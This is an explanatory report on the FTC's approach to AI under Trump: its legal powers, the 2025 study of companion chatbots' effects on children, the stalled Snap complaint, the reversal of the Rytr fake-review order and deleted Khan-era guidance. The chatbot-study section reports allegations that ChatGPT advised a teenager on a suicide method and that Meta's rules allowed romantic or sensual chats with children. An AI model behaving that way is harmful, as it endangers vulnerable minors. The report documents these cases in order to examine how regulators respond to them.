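# The FTC and AI under Donald Trump: the chatbot child-safety study and the retreat from Khan-era policy

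## The FTC's powers over AI and three views of how to use them

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main consumer protection agency in the United States. Congress created it in 1914, and it now enforces more than 80 statutes, according to *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), a Supreme Court ruling on how far the president controls the agency. Most of its work on artificial intelligence rests on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Congress added this ban in 1938, and it applies to chatbots in the same way as it applies to furnace repair.

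Andrew Ferguson, a Republican, has chaired the FTC since January 2025, when Donald Trump chose him to replace Lina Khan, Joe Biden's chair. Under Ferguson, the Commission has ordered seven companies to explain how their companion chatbots (chatbots that people talk to as a friend, confidant or partner) affect children and teenagers. It has also deregulated by setting aside a Khan-era order against an AI writing tool, after the White House told it in a plan to look for burdens on AI innovation. But in July 2026 it proposed a policy that would extend its reach by treating some undisclosed steering of AI answers as deception.

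### What counts as deceptive or unfair

The FTC (1983) set out its test for deception in a letter to Congress. The test first requires a claim, omission or practice that is likely to mislead, but the Commission does not have to show that anyone was actually misled. An omission counts if customers need the missing fact to avoid a false impression, but a company has no general duty to disclose everything that might be useful to them.

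Next, the Commission asks how a reasonable consumer would take the claim. A company is not liable for an unreasonable reading, such as a bakery customer's belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. If a company targets a particular group, such as children, one of the letter's examples, the Commission judges the claim as an ordinary member of that group would see it. A pro forma disclaimer may not be enough to correct a misleading claim. Finally, the point must be material, meaning likely to affect what people choose or do. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, along with anything that significantly involves health or safety.

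Suppose a company advertises a chatbot as safe for teenagers although its own tests show that the chatbot gives dangerous advice. A deception case would be straightforward because the company made a false, express claim about safety to teenagers and their parents. If the company promised nothing about safety, deception would be much harder to prove, and the FTC would probably allege unfairness instead.

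Unfairness requires no false statement. Under the FTC Act a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, if consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The FTC (1980) explained each part in an earlier letter to two senators, now known as the Unfairness Statement:

- **Substantial injury.** This usually means lost money, though unwarranted risks to health and safety can qualify too. Trivial or "merely speculative" harm does not, and emotional harm ordinarily does not. But a footnote adds that a "significant risk of concrete harm" may be enough.
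- **No outweighing benefit.** The Commission weighs what the practice does for buyers, and also what a remedy would cost society, including weaker incentives to innovate.
- **Not reasonably avoidable.** The FTC expects people to shop around and look after themselves. It steps in where a seller coerces buyers, withholds critical information or exerts undue influence over highly susceptible people.

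One of the letter's examples fits the chatbot debate well. In 1973 the Commission acted against Philip Morris for distributing free sample razor blades in a way that let small children get hold of them. It objected to the risk this created. But the case ended in a consent agreement, so it is weak evidence of what a court would accept, and the FTC concedes in the same letter that courts ultimately decide what "unfair" means.

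During the 1970s, according to an FTC account of the doctrine, the agency used unfairness to legislate against whatever it saw as violations of "public policy", which alarmed Congress. The 1980 letter, which set out a narrower test, was part of the response. Congress wrote the letter's cost-benefit test into the statute in 1994.

### Which FTC actions bind a company

The FTC has two main ways to compel answers before it accuses anyone of wrongdoing. One is a 6(b) order, named after a section of the FTC Act, which requires a company to answer written questions about its business in writing. The FTC (2025) explains in an overview of its powers that it can use these orders for wide-ranging studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose. It may publish parts of what it learns. The Commission can sue a company that refuses to reply, and after a formal notice and a 30-day grace period, the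 company owes a penalty for each day of default. *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (eCFR, 2025) sets the maximum at $698 a day, which is not much of a threat to a large AI developer. A 6(b) order does not require a company to change its products.

The FTC's consumer protection staff use civil investigative demands, instead of subpoenas, to investigate possible violations of the law. A demand can require documents, testimony, written answers and physical objects. A company may ask the Commission to narrow or cancel it, and if the company refuses to comply, the Commission has to ask a federal court to enforce it. Receiving a demand means only that the FTC is seeking information. These investigations are generally non-public, so outsiders may not hear of one unless the company mentions it.

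If the commissioners have "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, they can issue a complaint, which is an accusation and binds nobody. The case can go before an administrative law judge inside the agency, then to the commissioners, and then to a federal appeals court. The Commission can also go straight to a federal district court and ask for an injunction.

A company can settle an FTC case by signing a consent order. It accepts limits on its conduct without admitting liability, and it gives up its right to have a court review the order. The Commission then takes public comments, normally for 30 days, before deciding whether to make the order final. A final order binds only the company that signed it. Other companies read these orders for hints about what the FTC objects to, but a consent order is poor evidence that the legal theory behind it is right, since no judge has ruled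 on that theory in the case.

A policy statement has the least legal force of all. It gives the agency's view of "how it approaches the use of its statutory authority", in the words of the FTC's *Statement of Enforcement Principles Regarding “Unfair Methods of Competition”*. Ignoring a policy statement does not itself break the law, and the FTC would still have to prove that a company violated Section 5. Policy statements can still matter, since the unfairness test began as one and later became part of the statute.

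### What a violation can cost

A company that violates Section 5 for the first time does not normally face a civil penalty. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit makes this point about advertisers, and the same is true of AI developers.

Until 2021 the FTC got around the problem by seeking an injunction under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act and asking the judge to order refunds or the surrender of profits as well. It won $1.27 billion this way in a case over deceptive payday lending. Justia's *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021) recounts that the Supreme Court reversed the award because Section 13(b) does not authorize the payment of money. Cleary Gottlieb's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) describes a longer route that remains. The Commission must first win a cease-and-desist order in its own administrative proceedings, then sue for redress and show that a reasonable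 person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. That seems hard to prove for a new kind of AI product, where the legal duties are still in dispute.

Large penalties usually follow a second offense. A company that violates a final order faces a penalty of up to $53,088 per violation, so a thousand violations would carry a maximum of about $53 million. The same maximum applies to a company that knowingly breaks one of the FTC's trade regulation rules, or knowingly does something the Commission has already condemned in a litigated administrative case against someone else. A company can also agree to pay as part of a settlement, as DoNotPay, the seller of a "robot lawyer", did in a case that the FTC finalized in February 2025.

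The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which limits the collection of data from children under 13, lets the FTC seek civil penalties even for a first violation. These can reach $53,088 per violation per day, according to the law firm Reed Smith, and the FTC can also seek money for injured consumers. The Justice Department's *Disney Agrees to $10M Civil Penalty and Injunction* describes one such penalty. But COPPA does not govern what a chatbot says to a child, and it does not protect teenagers 13 and older. For the harms that worry parents most, such as a chatbot encouraging self-harm, the FTC must rely largely on Section 5, under which it can do little to a first offender beyond ordering it to stop.

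### Who runs the Commission

The FTC has five seats with seven-year terms, and no party may hold more than three. In January 2025 it had three Democrats and two Republicans. Trump made Ferguson chair on his first day in office, which did not require Senate consent because Ferguson was already a commissioner. Khan resigned a few weeks later. In March, Trump fired the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The FTC Act let a president remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Trump alleged none of these. NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump’s Power Over Independent Agencies* quotes the termination letters, which called the commissioners' continued service "inconsistent with my administration's priorities".

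Both sued, though Bedoya later dropped out to look for other work. Slaughter won in the district court under *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent about the firing of an FTC commissioner. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 and overruled what was left of that precedent. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the FTC plainly exercises executive power, so the president must be able to remove its members at will. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the Constitution contains nothing specific about removal and that the ruling unsettles more than a century of practice.

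The decision gives presidents "a powerful tool to impose policy priorities" on such agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Commissioners can therefore no longer safely decline when a White House AI plan includes a request for the FTC to review its old cases. In practice, this had probably been true since March 2025, when the firings showed that commissioners could lose their jobs for disagreeing.

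The Commission has since shrunk further. Melissa Holyoak, a Republican, was still signing statements with Ferguson in September 2025 but had left by June 2026, leaving only Ferguson and Mark Meador, both Republicans. Membership had not changed by the start of December, but it may soon. In November, Trump withdrew the nomination of David MacNeil, a car-accessories executive, and nominated Chris Mufarrige, who runs the FTC's consumer protection work. Godoy (2026), in *Trump’s latest FTC commissioner pick faces senate hearing*, reported that Mufarrige would face senators on December 1, with the administration hurrying to confirm nominees before Democrats take control of Congress in January. Mufarrige would be the third Republican, the most the law allows from one party. For now, the Commission has no Democrat to vote against its AI decisions or publish dissents.

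### Three views of the job

Ferguson wants the FTC to enforce existing law rather than pursue new legal theories. In a speech to car dealers, quoted by the critic Keith Fentonmiller in Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026), he said that enforcement ought to be "guided by the law" and not by ideology or politics. The law firm Perkins Coie reports that the agency's leadership does not want to "bend the law" to regulate AI. Ferguson has still backed cases against companies that use AI to break the law or exaggerate what their AI can do, and he promised from the start to make children's online privacy a priority. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he also doubts the sincerity of AI companies that ask for safety rules while seeking antitrust exemptions.

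Khan and many consumer advocates want the agency to act when a harm is foreseeable, before it has spread. The Khan-era complaint against the AI writing tool, for example, alleged that the tool's review-writing feature was likely to "pollute the marketplace with a glut of fake reviews", as lawyers at Proskauer recount. Khan also favored rules that covered a whole practice at once. She defended a 2024 ban on most noncompete clauses on the ground that they "keep wages low, suppress new ideas", while Ferguson prefers to challenge such clauses case by case. The statute gives some support for acting early because it covers injury that is merely "likely". But it is hard to show that a predicted harm is a concrete risk and not the speculative kind that the FTC disclaimed in 1980. Meador accuses Khan of putting personal and political priorities ahead of the agency's competition mission (Keith 2026,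 *FTC’s Mark Meador Takes a Few Jabs at Lina Khan*).

Free-speech and free-market critics fear an FTC that polices what AI models say, whichever party runs it. They point to 1978, when the agency proposed limits on television advertising of sugary food to children, the *Washington Post* mocked the agency as a "great national nanny", and Congress cut back its powers. Fentonmiller criticized the July 2026 proposal in Techdirt, writing that "what the FTC calls 'steering' is what the Supreme Court calls editing". He also cites Timothy Muris, the FTC chairman who declined in 2004 to challenge the Fox News slogan "Fair and Balanced" and said that judging news content was a task for "the American people, not a government agency". Fentonmiller does not object to ordinary false-advertising cases and thinks Ferguson was right to vote for the one against DoNotPay. He and Ferguson agree that the FTC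 can act against false claims a company makes about its model, but they disagree about whether it should police what the model itself says.

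## The chatbot study: gather evidence first, or sue now

The FTC sent its orders to the seven chatbot companies in September 2025. Ferguson wanted their evidence before he brought any lawsuit, although the Commission had voted eight months earlier to pursue one of the seven, Snap, over its chatbot's risks to young users. By early December 2026, the FTC had still not published a report on the study. Whether Ferguson was right to wait depends partly on what the FTC can learn from the study and partly on what has happened in the meantime.

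### What led to the study

In October 2024 a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Adam Raine, 16, took his own life in April 2025 and left a long record of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Meador (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador*, recounts the allegations that ChatGPT told Raine he did not owe anyone his survival and advised him on the method he was planning to use.

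He also cites an August 2025 Reuters report that Meta's internal rules expressly allowed its chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". A written rule could matter more to a regulator than a single terrible conversation, because it is evidence of what the company decided to permit, while a company can describe one conversation as a failure it tried to prevent.

Melissa Holyoak had asked for a study in speeches in April and June 2025 (Holyoak 2025, *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*), before the Raine lawsuit and the report on Meta's rules. She wanted to know how companion chatbots affect teenagers' friendships and mental health. She was also worried by press reports that employees had warned their companies about releasing these products without enough protection for young users.

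### What the companies had to report

The FTC announced the 6(b) orders for its study on September 11. They went to Alphabet, Character Technologies (which runs Character.AI), Instagram and its parent Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The three commissioners, all Republicans, voted 3–0 to issue them.

Each company had 45 days to answer 23 numbered requests under oath, most of them covering the period since January 2022. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* defines a companion product as a generative AI program that can simulate human-like communication, for example by offering emotional support, advice or entertainment. That definition covers general-purpose assistants like ChatGPT as well as apps sold as virtual friends.

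Many of the requests concern revenue and the time people spend chatting. Companies had to state their monthly revenue from each product, split by age group, and explain any connection they had drawn between revenue and time spent. They also had to report how many minutes a day users spend chatting, at the median and at the 75th and 95th percentiles. The 95th percentile is probably the most useful figure, because a typical teenager might chat for a few minutes a day while the heaviest users chat for hours.

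The FTC asked companies to list the 100 most popular characters in each age group and explain how they approve new ones, including those that users create. For the top 25 in each group, it also asked for the system prompts, the standing instructions that shape how a character behaves. Companies also had to explain how they decided whether to allow sexually themed conversations and provide statistics on how often minors received sexual replies.

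The requests about testing could matter most in a later lawsuit. Companies had to describe how they looked for harm before and after release, list every safeguard they considered, and explain why they rejected any of them. They also had to hand over concerns their employees and contractors had raised. A company that knew of a cheap safeguard and turned it down would struggle to argue, under the unfairness test, that its product's benefits outweighed an injury it could easily have prevented.

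The FTC similarly asked which age checks companies use to enforce age limits, which they considered and dropped, and what they do when a user mentions in conversation that they are a child. Companies had to produce their public statements about risks, intended ages and parental controls, including what they told app stores. They also had to say what conversation data they keep, what they infer from it, whom they share it with or sell it to, and whether parents can have it deleted.

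The orders separate children under 13, teenagers from 13 to 17 and adults from 18 to 24, but they group everyone aged 25 or older together, so they do not require separate figures for older adults. Yet the FTC's *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information from Companies*, which authorized the study, names "children and the elderly" as vulnerable groups. Senators have also asked the FTC to cover older adults.

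### How the commissioners explained their votes

Ferguson said protecting children online is a top priority, "and so is fostering innovation". He said the United States should keep "its role as a global leader" in the AI industry while the FTC considers the effects on children. He did not say what the Commission should do if the two goals conflict, for instance if a safeguard makes a chatbot much less popular.

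Holyoak's statement discusses innovation before it discusses children. She opens with Trump's AI Action Plan, the July 2025 White House plan that called for removing unnecessary regulatory barriers, and says the FTC is committed to letting AI "develop and reach its potential". She then describes the study as a way to inform the public, lawmakers and the FTC's own enforcement.

Meador opened with Raine's death and called chatbots that endorse sexual exploitation and physical harm "a threat of a wholly new order". He too cited the Action Plan, but used its admission that researchers poorly understand how advanced AI systems work as a reason to investigate. He described chatbots as "products like any other", whose makers must obey consumer protection law, and said the Commission "should not hesitate to act" if the facts show a violation.

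His wording leaves room for enforcement, but he expects the facts to come first from "subsequent and appropriately targeted law enforcement inquiries". The resolution may make those inquiries easier, because it authorizes "any and all compulsory process" and cites the section of the FTC Act that covers civil investigative demands. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) told clients that the FTC was laying the groundwork for possible policy or enforcement.

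### The Snap complaint

The FTC had already investigated one of the seven companies, Snap. In 2023 Snap added My AI, a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's technology, to its Snapchat app. Users can ask it to suggest dinner recipes or plan trips, among other things (Los Angeles Times, 2025). FTC staff began looking at My AI while checking whether Snap was obeying a 2014 settlement. On January 16, 2025, four days before Trump took office, the Commission announced that it had referred a complaint against Snap to the Justice Department. It had found "reason to believe" that Snap was violating the law or about to do so (*Statement of the Federal Trade Commission In the Matter of Snap, Inc*, 2025).

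The FTC must refer a case to the Justice Department when a company has broken a settlement or when the agency wants civil penalties, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Refers Snap Case Over AI Chatbot to Justice Department* (2025). The Snap referral therefore suggests that the Commission wanted more than a promise to behave better. The three Democrats voted for the referral, and Ferguson and Holyoak were absent.

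In *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson In the Matter of Snap, Inc* (2025), Ferguson called the closed meeting "farcical" and opposed the complaint. He wrote that the complaint misread Section 5 and was "in direct conflict with the guarantees of the First Amendment", and he promised a detailed explanation if the Justice Department filed the case. Snap said that the FTC "lacks concrete evidence" (Reuters, *US FTC refers complaint about Snapchat use of AI chatbot to Justice*, 2025). The complaint is still secret, so outsiders cannot judge whether the evidence was thin or whether Ferguson's legal objections were sound.

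The case then stalled. Rebecca Slaughter, the Democrat who was fighting her dismissal in court, complained on CNBC on September 5, 2025 that "the public does not know what has happened to that complaint", according to Newsio's *FTC commissioner questions status of Snap AI chatbot complaint* (2025). The FTC announced its study six days later. Snap's *2025 Annual Report* states that the complaint returned to the FTC because the Justice Department did not act within the time the statute allows. It adds that the FTC had taken no further action on the complaint and that Snap had "no indication they will".

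Ferguson's Commission has had a complaint against Snap ready and the power to pursue it, and has instead sent the company a questionnaire. That is consistent with his view that the complaint was unlawful, but it means lack of evidence cannot be the whole reason the FTC has not sued over a chatbot's effects on children.

### The case for studying first

Ferguson defended his approach in a June 2026 interview with the regulatory news service MLex (2026). He argued that debate about companion chatbots relies mostly on anecdotes and high-profile incidents, and he hoped the report would be useful to Congress and state legislators. He also wanted the FTC to understand chatbots before suing their makers, saying, "I don't want to learn about the market through enforcement."

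This argument is strong for lawmakers, because only the companies know how many 14-year-olds spend hours a day with a chatbot, or how often a safety filter fails. A lawsuit can uncover one company's records, but it would not show how several companies compare, or whether a safeguard that one rejected as impractical worked well for another.

The study could also help with ordinary deception cases. Ferguson told MLex that the companies' answers would show what consumers expect from chatbots, which would help the FTC judge whether companies' claims about their products are false. Companies had to supply both their public claims and their internal research, so staff can check whether they contradict each other.

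It is harder to see why the FTC should wait for the report before suing anyone. It can decide whether one company misled parents without studying the whole industry, and it can send that company a civil investigative demand while the study continues. If Ferguson still believes, as he argued in the Snap case, that the First Amendment bars such a complaint, data on how long teenagers spend on My AI should not change his mind. A court could settle the First Amendment question, but only if someone brings a case.

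Ferguson does not object to other people suing. He told MLex that he had "respect" for Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, who had just sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. His own agency has been more cautious. The FTC's *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), given to the Senate in April, describes its AI policy as "targeting bad actors who undermine innovation through deception". One of its examples is Workado, which advertised a detector of AI-written text as nearly 99% accurate when, the FTC alleged, it did no better than a coin flip. The agency has since become bolder in at least one respect, opening an investigation before the chatbot report was ready, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*.

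### What happened in the meantime

Ferguson estimates that the FTC usually takes about five years to complete a 6(b) study. He expects to publish this one in 2027 and says he chose the companies "very selectively" to keep it short. The 45-day deadline for the companies' answers would have fallen around the end of October 2025. In June 2026 Ferguson said that the companies were cooperating and that data was already arriving, so the FTC may still have been waiting for some answers. The order lets companies negotiate narrower requests with FTC staff, which could explain a delay.

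Meanwhile, companies have kept changing their chatbots. By the time the FTC sent its orders, Meta had put interim limits on its chatbots discussing self-harm, eating disorders and romance with teenagers, The Washington Times (2025) reported. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT later in September 2025, and a month after that, Character.AI announced it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats. Much of what the FTC collects will describe chatbots before these changes. That is still useful for establishing what companies knew at the time, but less useful to legislators deciding what to require now.

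It is unclear how well the new safeguards work. In *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, an article on a blog about chatbot failures, Brinsa cites a test of ChatGPT in which two of four linked parent accounts received no warning during deliberately high-risk conversations. Four accounts are far too few to estimate a failure rate. The FTC could get a much better estimate from OpenAI's records, which is a point in favor of the study if it is published while the safeguard is still in use.

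Character.AI has since gone into bankruptcy. According to Brinsa, a bidder has offered $10 million for assets that include the app and the records of what people told it, and the sale depends on transferring those records without new consent from users. The FTC had warned of this kind of risk in its resolution, which said that children may confide in a chatbot as if it were a friend and that companies may then sell what they learn. A study cannot stop such a sale, but a deception case might if Character.AI had promised users that it would handle their records differently. The FTC would have to act before the records changed hands.

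Ferguson said the last thing he wanted was a report on an industry that no longer looked as it did when he started. The industry has already partly changed, since one of the seven recipients is in bankruptcy.

States are acting without waiting for the FTC. By June 2026, more than 35 had introduced or enacted restrictions on companion chatbots, mostly to prevent them from encouraging self-harm or producing sexual content, according to MLex. At least seven had enacted specific rules on how chatbots interact with minors, including California, Colorado, Idaho and Washington. Oregon has passed such a law and sued OpenAI. Families and vulnerable adults have also sued, and at least 20 of their cases are over a death. In Congress, the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously backed a bill in April to bar minors from companion chatbots, though its members expected it to be difficult to pass.

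These laws will produce evidence, since researchers can compare states that restrict chatbots with states that do not. But legislators wrote them without the data that Ferguson thinks they need, and a report in 2027 can help them only to correct the laws. On balance, the study was worth starting and probably worth finishing. But it is a weak reason for Ferguson to hold back cases against individual companies, because the FTC could have pursued them at the same time.

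### Age checks and bans

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety. She argues that many of them copy ineffective ideas from social media policy, such as age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans. She says a ban would cut children off from useful tools, and differing state laws would make compliance harder without protecting children much. She prefers transparency, parental controls, industry standards and "targeted safeguards that address documented harms".

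The last of these depends on someone documenting the harms, so her argument also supports the FTC's study. She argues persuasively against blanket bans, since the same chatbot that gives one teenager dangerous advice may help another with algebra. Her case against age verification is less convincing, because parental controls and teen settings protect a 13-year-old only if the company knows the user is 13, and a child can easily enter a false date of birth.

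The FTC favors age checks. COPPA requires a parent's consent before companies collect personal data from a child under 13, but a company may have to collect data to find out who is under 13. On February 25, 2026, the Commission said it would not bring COPPA cases over information that operators collect, use or disclose solely to determine a user's age, according to Mayer Brown's *FTC Issues Policy Statement on Age Verification Technologies Under COPPA* (2026). The policy covers services for general or mixed audiences, which would include most chatbots. To qualify, according to Frankfurt Kurnit, companies must use the data for nothing else, keep it secure, give clear notice, make sure outside vendors protect it, and choose a reasonably accurate method.

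Mufarrige, the FTC's head of consumer protection, called age-verification tools "some of the most child-protective technologies to emerge in decades", according to Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Signals Relaxed COPPA Enforcement for Age-Verification Technologies*. The FTC had held a workshop on age verification in January. Its study had also asked the seven chatbot companies which age checks they had tried or rejected, and why, but the FTC endorsed the technology without waiting to publish their answers. It now plans a formal review of the COPPA Rule to address age verification more broadly.

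## The withdrawn order and deleted guidance: who answers for misuse of an AI tool

The White House's AI Action Plan, published on July 23, 2025, gave the FTC two jobs. The first was to review all investigations begun under Biden to ensure they did not "advance theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation". The second was to review its final orders, consent decrees and injunctions, and to seek to change or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation. The plan does not define an undue burden, and the phrase does not come from the FTC Act. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, lists both jobs under "recommended policy actions", though the FTC has since written that the plan "requires" the review of its orders.

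Bloomberg Law's *FTC's AI Enforcement Review Gives Companies Chance at Reprieve* (2025) put the number of orders and injunctions at more than a dozen. In the article, Maneesha Mithal, a former FTC official, called the FTC's AI enforcement review another "signal of AI deregulation at the federal level." So far the FTC appears to have canceled one order, against a small company called Rytr. The case raises the question of who is responsible when customers use an AI tool to deceive other people.

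### The review-writing feature

Rytr sells an AI writing assistant with 43 "use cases", such as emails, blog posts and product descriptions. From April 2021 it offered one called "Testimonial & Review". A user chose a language, a level of creativity and a tone such as "critical" or "funny". The user then entered a few keywords or a title and received up to three draft reviews. For $29 a month, a subscriber could generate unlimited reviews.

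The drafts contained details the user had not supplied. The FTC's *Complaint*, announced in September 2024, gives several examples. One user entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo", and the tool produced a review by a delighted dog owner whose pet was shedding less and had a shinier coat. Another user asked about a nearby roofing company and received a review by a supposed roofer who had used the company for over two years.

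Some subscribers generated far more reviews than any honest customer could need. The FTC counted 24 who had each generated more than 10,000. One subscriber generated over 83,000 reviews of packing and moving services. Another generated over 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022 alone.

### The case against Rytr

The three Democrats then on the Commission alleged that Rytr had violated Section 5 in two ways. One allegation relied on means and instrumentalities, the doctrine that a firm can be liable for supplying others with the tools to deceive. The doctrine dates to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a clothing company that falsely labeled its goods as wool. The retailers knew the labels were false, but the Court held the company responsible for giving them the means to deceive shoppers. On the majority's theory, Rytr likewise supplied its subscribers with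 false reviews to post.

The other allegation was unfairness. The majority argued that fake reviews lead people to waste money and take sales away from honest businesses, and that readers cannot avoid the harm because they cannot tell the reviews from real ones. It saw no benefits to weigh against this harm because it believed the feature had "no or de minimis reasonable, legitimate use". The FTC later told a member of the public that the tool was designed to produce thousands of detailed reviews from almost no input, and that these would not reflect a real consumer's experience. This was the majority's best point, because Rytr's software made up details, such as the shinier coat, that someone writing a fake review in a word processor would have to invent.

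But the complaint contained no evidence of actual harm. It did not identify any Rytr review that had been posted or any shopper who had been misled by one. A claim of likely injury did not necessarily require such evidence, but without it the majority had to rely on inference. The inference is strong for the subscriber with 39,200 reviews of replica goods, since it is hard to think of an honest use for them. It is much weaker for someone who generated two or three drafts, and the complaint gives no figures for such light users.

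Rytr settled, accepting a ban on offering any service dedicated to or promoted for generating reviews or testimonials. The Commission made the order final in December 2024. The order did not restrict the company's other tools, as the consumer group Truth in Advertising pointed out. Rytr had already stopped offering the review feature before the FTC announced the case.

### The Republican dissents

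Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, accepted that a company can be liable for a product with no real use except deception, such as the punch boards that retailers once used for illegal lotteries. He also accepted liability when a supplier knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use its product to break the law. But he thought neither ground applied to Rytr, because a consumer could use the tool to draft an honest review and correct any mistakes before posting it.

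He argued that if possible misuse were enough to condemn a product, the FTC could also condemn pencils, printers and word processors. He cited a 1984 copyright case in which the Supreme Court declined to hold the maker of Betamax video recorders liable for its customers' illegal copying, because the machines had substantial lawful uses. He added that the complaint threatened free speech, since Rytr's product helps people write. SIIA, a software trade association, took his side in its *Letter to FTC on Rytr Order* (2024).

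In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2024) disputed the unfairness claim. She described the feature as a drafting aid and asked why Rytr would offer three variants if it expected people to post them without checking them. She argued that even an invented detail could help. A dog owner who reads in a draft that a shampoo reduced shedding might remember that it increased it, and say so in the review. She also thought a complete ban went too far even if Rytr had broken the law. More broadly, she worried that a settlement can change how other companies behave even if a court would reject the legal theory behind it. Yet she conceded in a footnote that some of the high-volume drafts "seem likely to have been fake if used".

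The two sides were closer on the law than they sounded. Ferguson wrote that if the tool had no legitimate use, he "might agree" with the decision to file the complaint. Much of the dispute was therefore about how people used the feature. Investigators could have checked this by searching review sites for text from subscribers' drafts.

The majority could also have brought a narrower case. Rytr's records showed 83,000 reviews from one subscriber, so the FTC could have alleged that the company had reason to know what its heaviest users were doing. It could then have asked for a limit on volume instead of a ban. That case would have come much closer to meeting Ferguson's test.

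### The reversal

On December 22, 2025, Ferguson and Meador voted 2–0 to set the order aside. Mufarrige, the head of consumer protection, said in the FTC's announcement that condemning a technology for its potential misuse was inconsistent with the law. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* largely follows the legal reasoning of the two dissents. The commissioners found no allegation that Rytr had itself created deceptive marketing, or that it knew or should have known that customers were using its reviews to break the law. They also rejected the claim that the tool was inherently deceptive. On unfairness, they found that the complaint neither showed a likely injury nor properly weighed the benefits.

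They misdescribed the complaint in one place, writing that it "acknowledges" honest uses for Rytr's platform, including an editable first draft of a review. The paragraph they cite says only that the service generates "genuine-sounding, detailed reviews quickly and with little user effort". Honest uses probably do exist, but the 2024 majority never acknowledged that the review feature had any significant ones.

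The policy reasoning adds little to the legal reasoning. The commissioners argued that because Rytr had not broken the law, the order protected nobody and so burdened innovation unduly. Ferguson had reached the same legal conclusion ten months before the Action Plan came out. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that the FTC would cancel a legally sound order merely because it burdened an AI company.

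Rytr consented to the change and waived its right to formal notice and 30 days to respond. With no Democrats left on the Commission, nobody with a formal role in the case argued for keeping the order. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* predicts that the agency will want evidence of consumer harm before it alleges unfairness. Other companies can use the decision to argue against a broad reading of means and instrumentalities, according to JD Supra's *Restrictions Imposed on Use of FTC "Means and Instrumentalities" Liability*.

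The business that uses a fake AI review is now mainly responsible for it. A separate FTC rule, in force since October 21, 2024, bans fake reviews, including AI-generated ones, and lets courts impose civil penalties for knowing violations, according to the law firm Revision Legal. But to enforce the rule, the FTC would have to trace reviews to the businesses behind them one by one, while a case against the toolmaker could cut off the supply.

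A toolmaker can still be liable if it knows, or has reason to know, what a customer is doing. This may tempt some companies to avoid looking closely at their records, though those that ignore obvious signs should still be liable because they had "reason to know." The reasoning in Rytr would offer little protection to the maker of a companion chatbot that encourages a teenager to self-harm, because the chatbot's words reach the victim directly, with no dishonest customer in between.

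### The deleted posts

The FTC had begun removing Khan-era material well before the Action Plan. By March 2025 the agency had removed more than 300 posts from its business blog, where it explained how companies could comply with the law. Engadget's *The FTC has removed all business blog posts from the Biden administration* reported that no posts dated between December 21, 2020 and March 7, 2025 remained. The missing posts included advice on AI and on how large technology companies use customer data. A current or former FTC official told *Wired* that telling industry what the agency expects is "in some ways the most important part of enforcement action".

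Three posts about AI stayed on the agency's technology blog until that summer. Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan's Thoughts on AI* gives the months when they disappeared.

| Post | Published | Removed | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Consumers Are Voicing Concerns About AI" | October 3, 2023 | August 2025 | Complaints about AI from the public |
| "On Open-Weights Foundation Models" | July 10, 2024 | September 2025 | Benefits and risks of freely downloadable models |
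| "AI and the Risk of Consumer Harm" | January 3, 2025 | August 2025 | How companies should prevent harm |

The oldest post was fairly weak evidence about AI itself. The legal blog Inside Privacy noted at the time that FTC staff acknowledged they had not investigated whether the complaints matched what AI products did.

The removal of the open-weights post puzzled observers because the post largely agreed with Trump's policy. The Action Plan has a section on encouraging open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. FTC staff had written that these models could encourage innovation and competition and reduce costs, but warned that scammers could use them too. Jung (2024), whose organization is often skeptical of regulation, told the commissioners in *Comments of Andy Jung, TechFreedom, at the FTC Open Commission Meeting* that they were wise to celebrate such models. Gizmodo asked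 the FTC for comment during a government shutdown and received only an automatic reply. Perhaps the agency was removing work from Khan's time regardless of what that work recommended, but the FTC has not confirmed this.

An FTC source told *Wired* that the removals raised "serious compliance concerns" under the Federal Records Act and the Open Government Data Act, according to Common Dreams' *Trump FTC Deletes Lina Khan-Era Blog Posts*. Under Biden, the agency had left older guidance online and put warning labels on advice it disagreed with. Taking down a web page does not necessarily destroy the government's record of it, so the Federal Records Act concern probably depends on whether the FTC kept copies. Outside groups have archived some of the posts.

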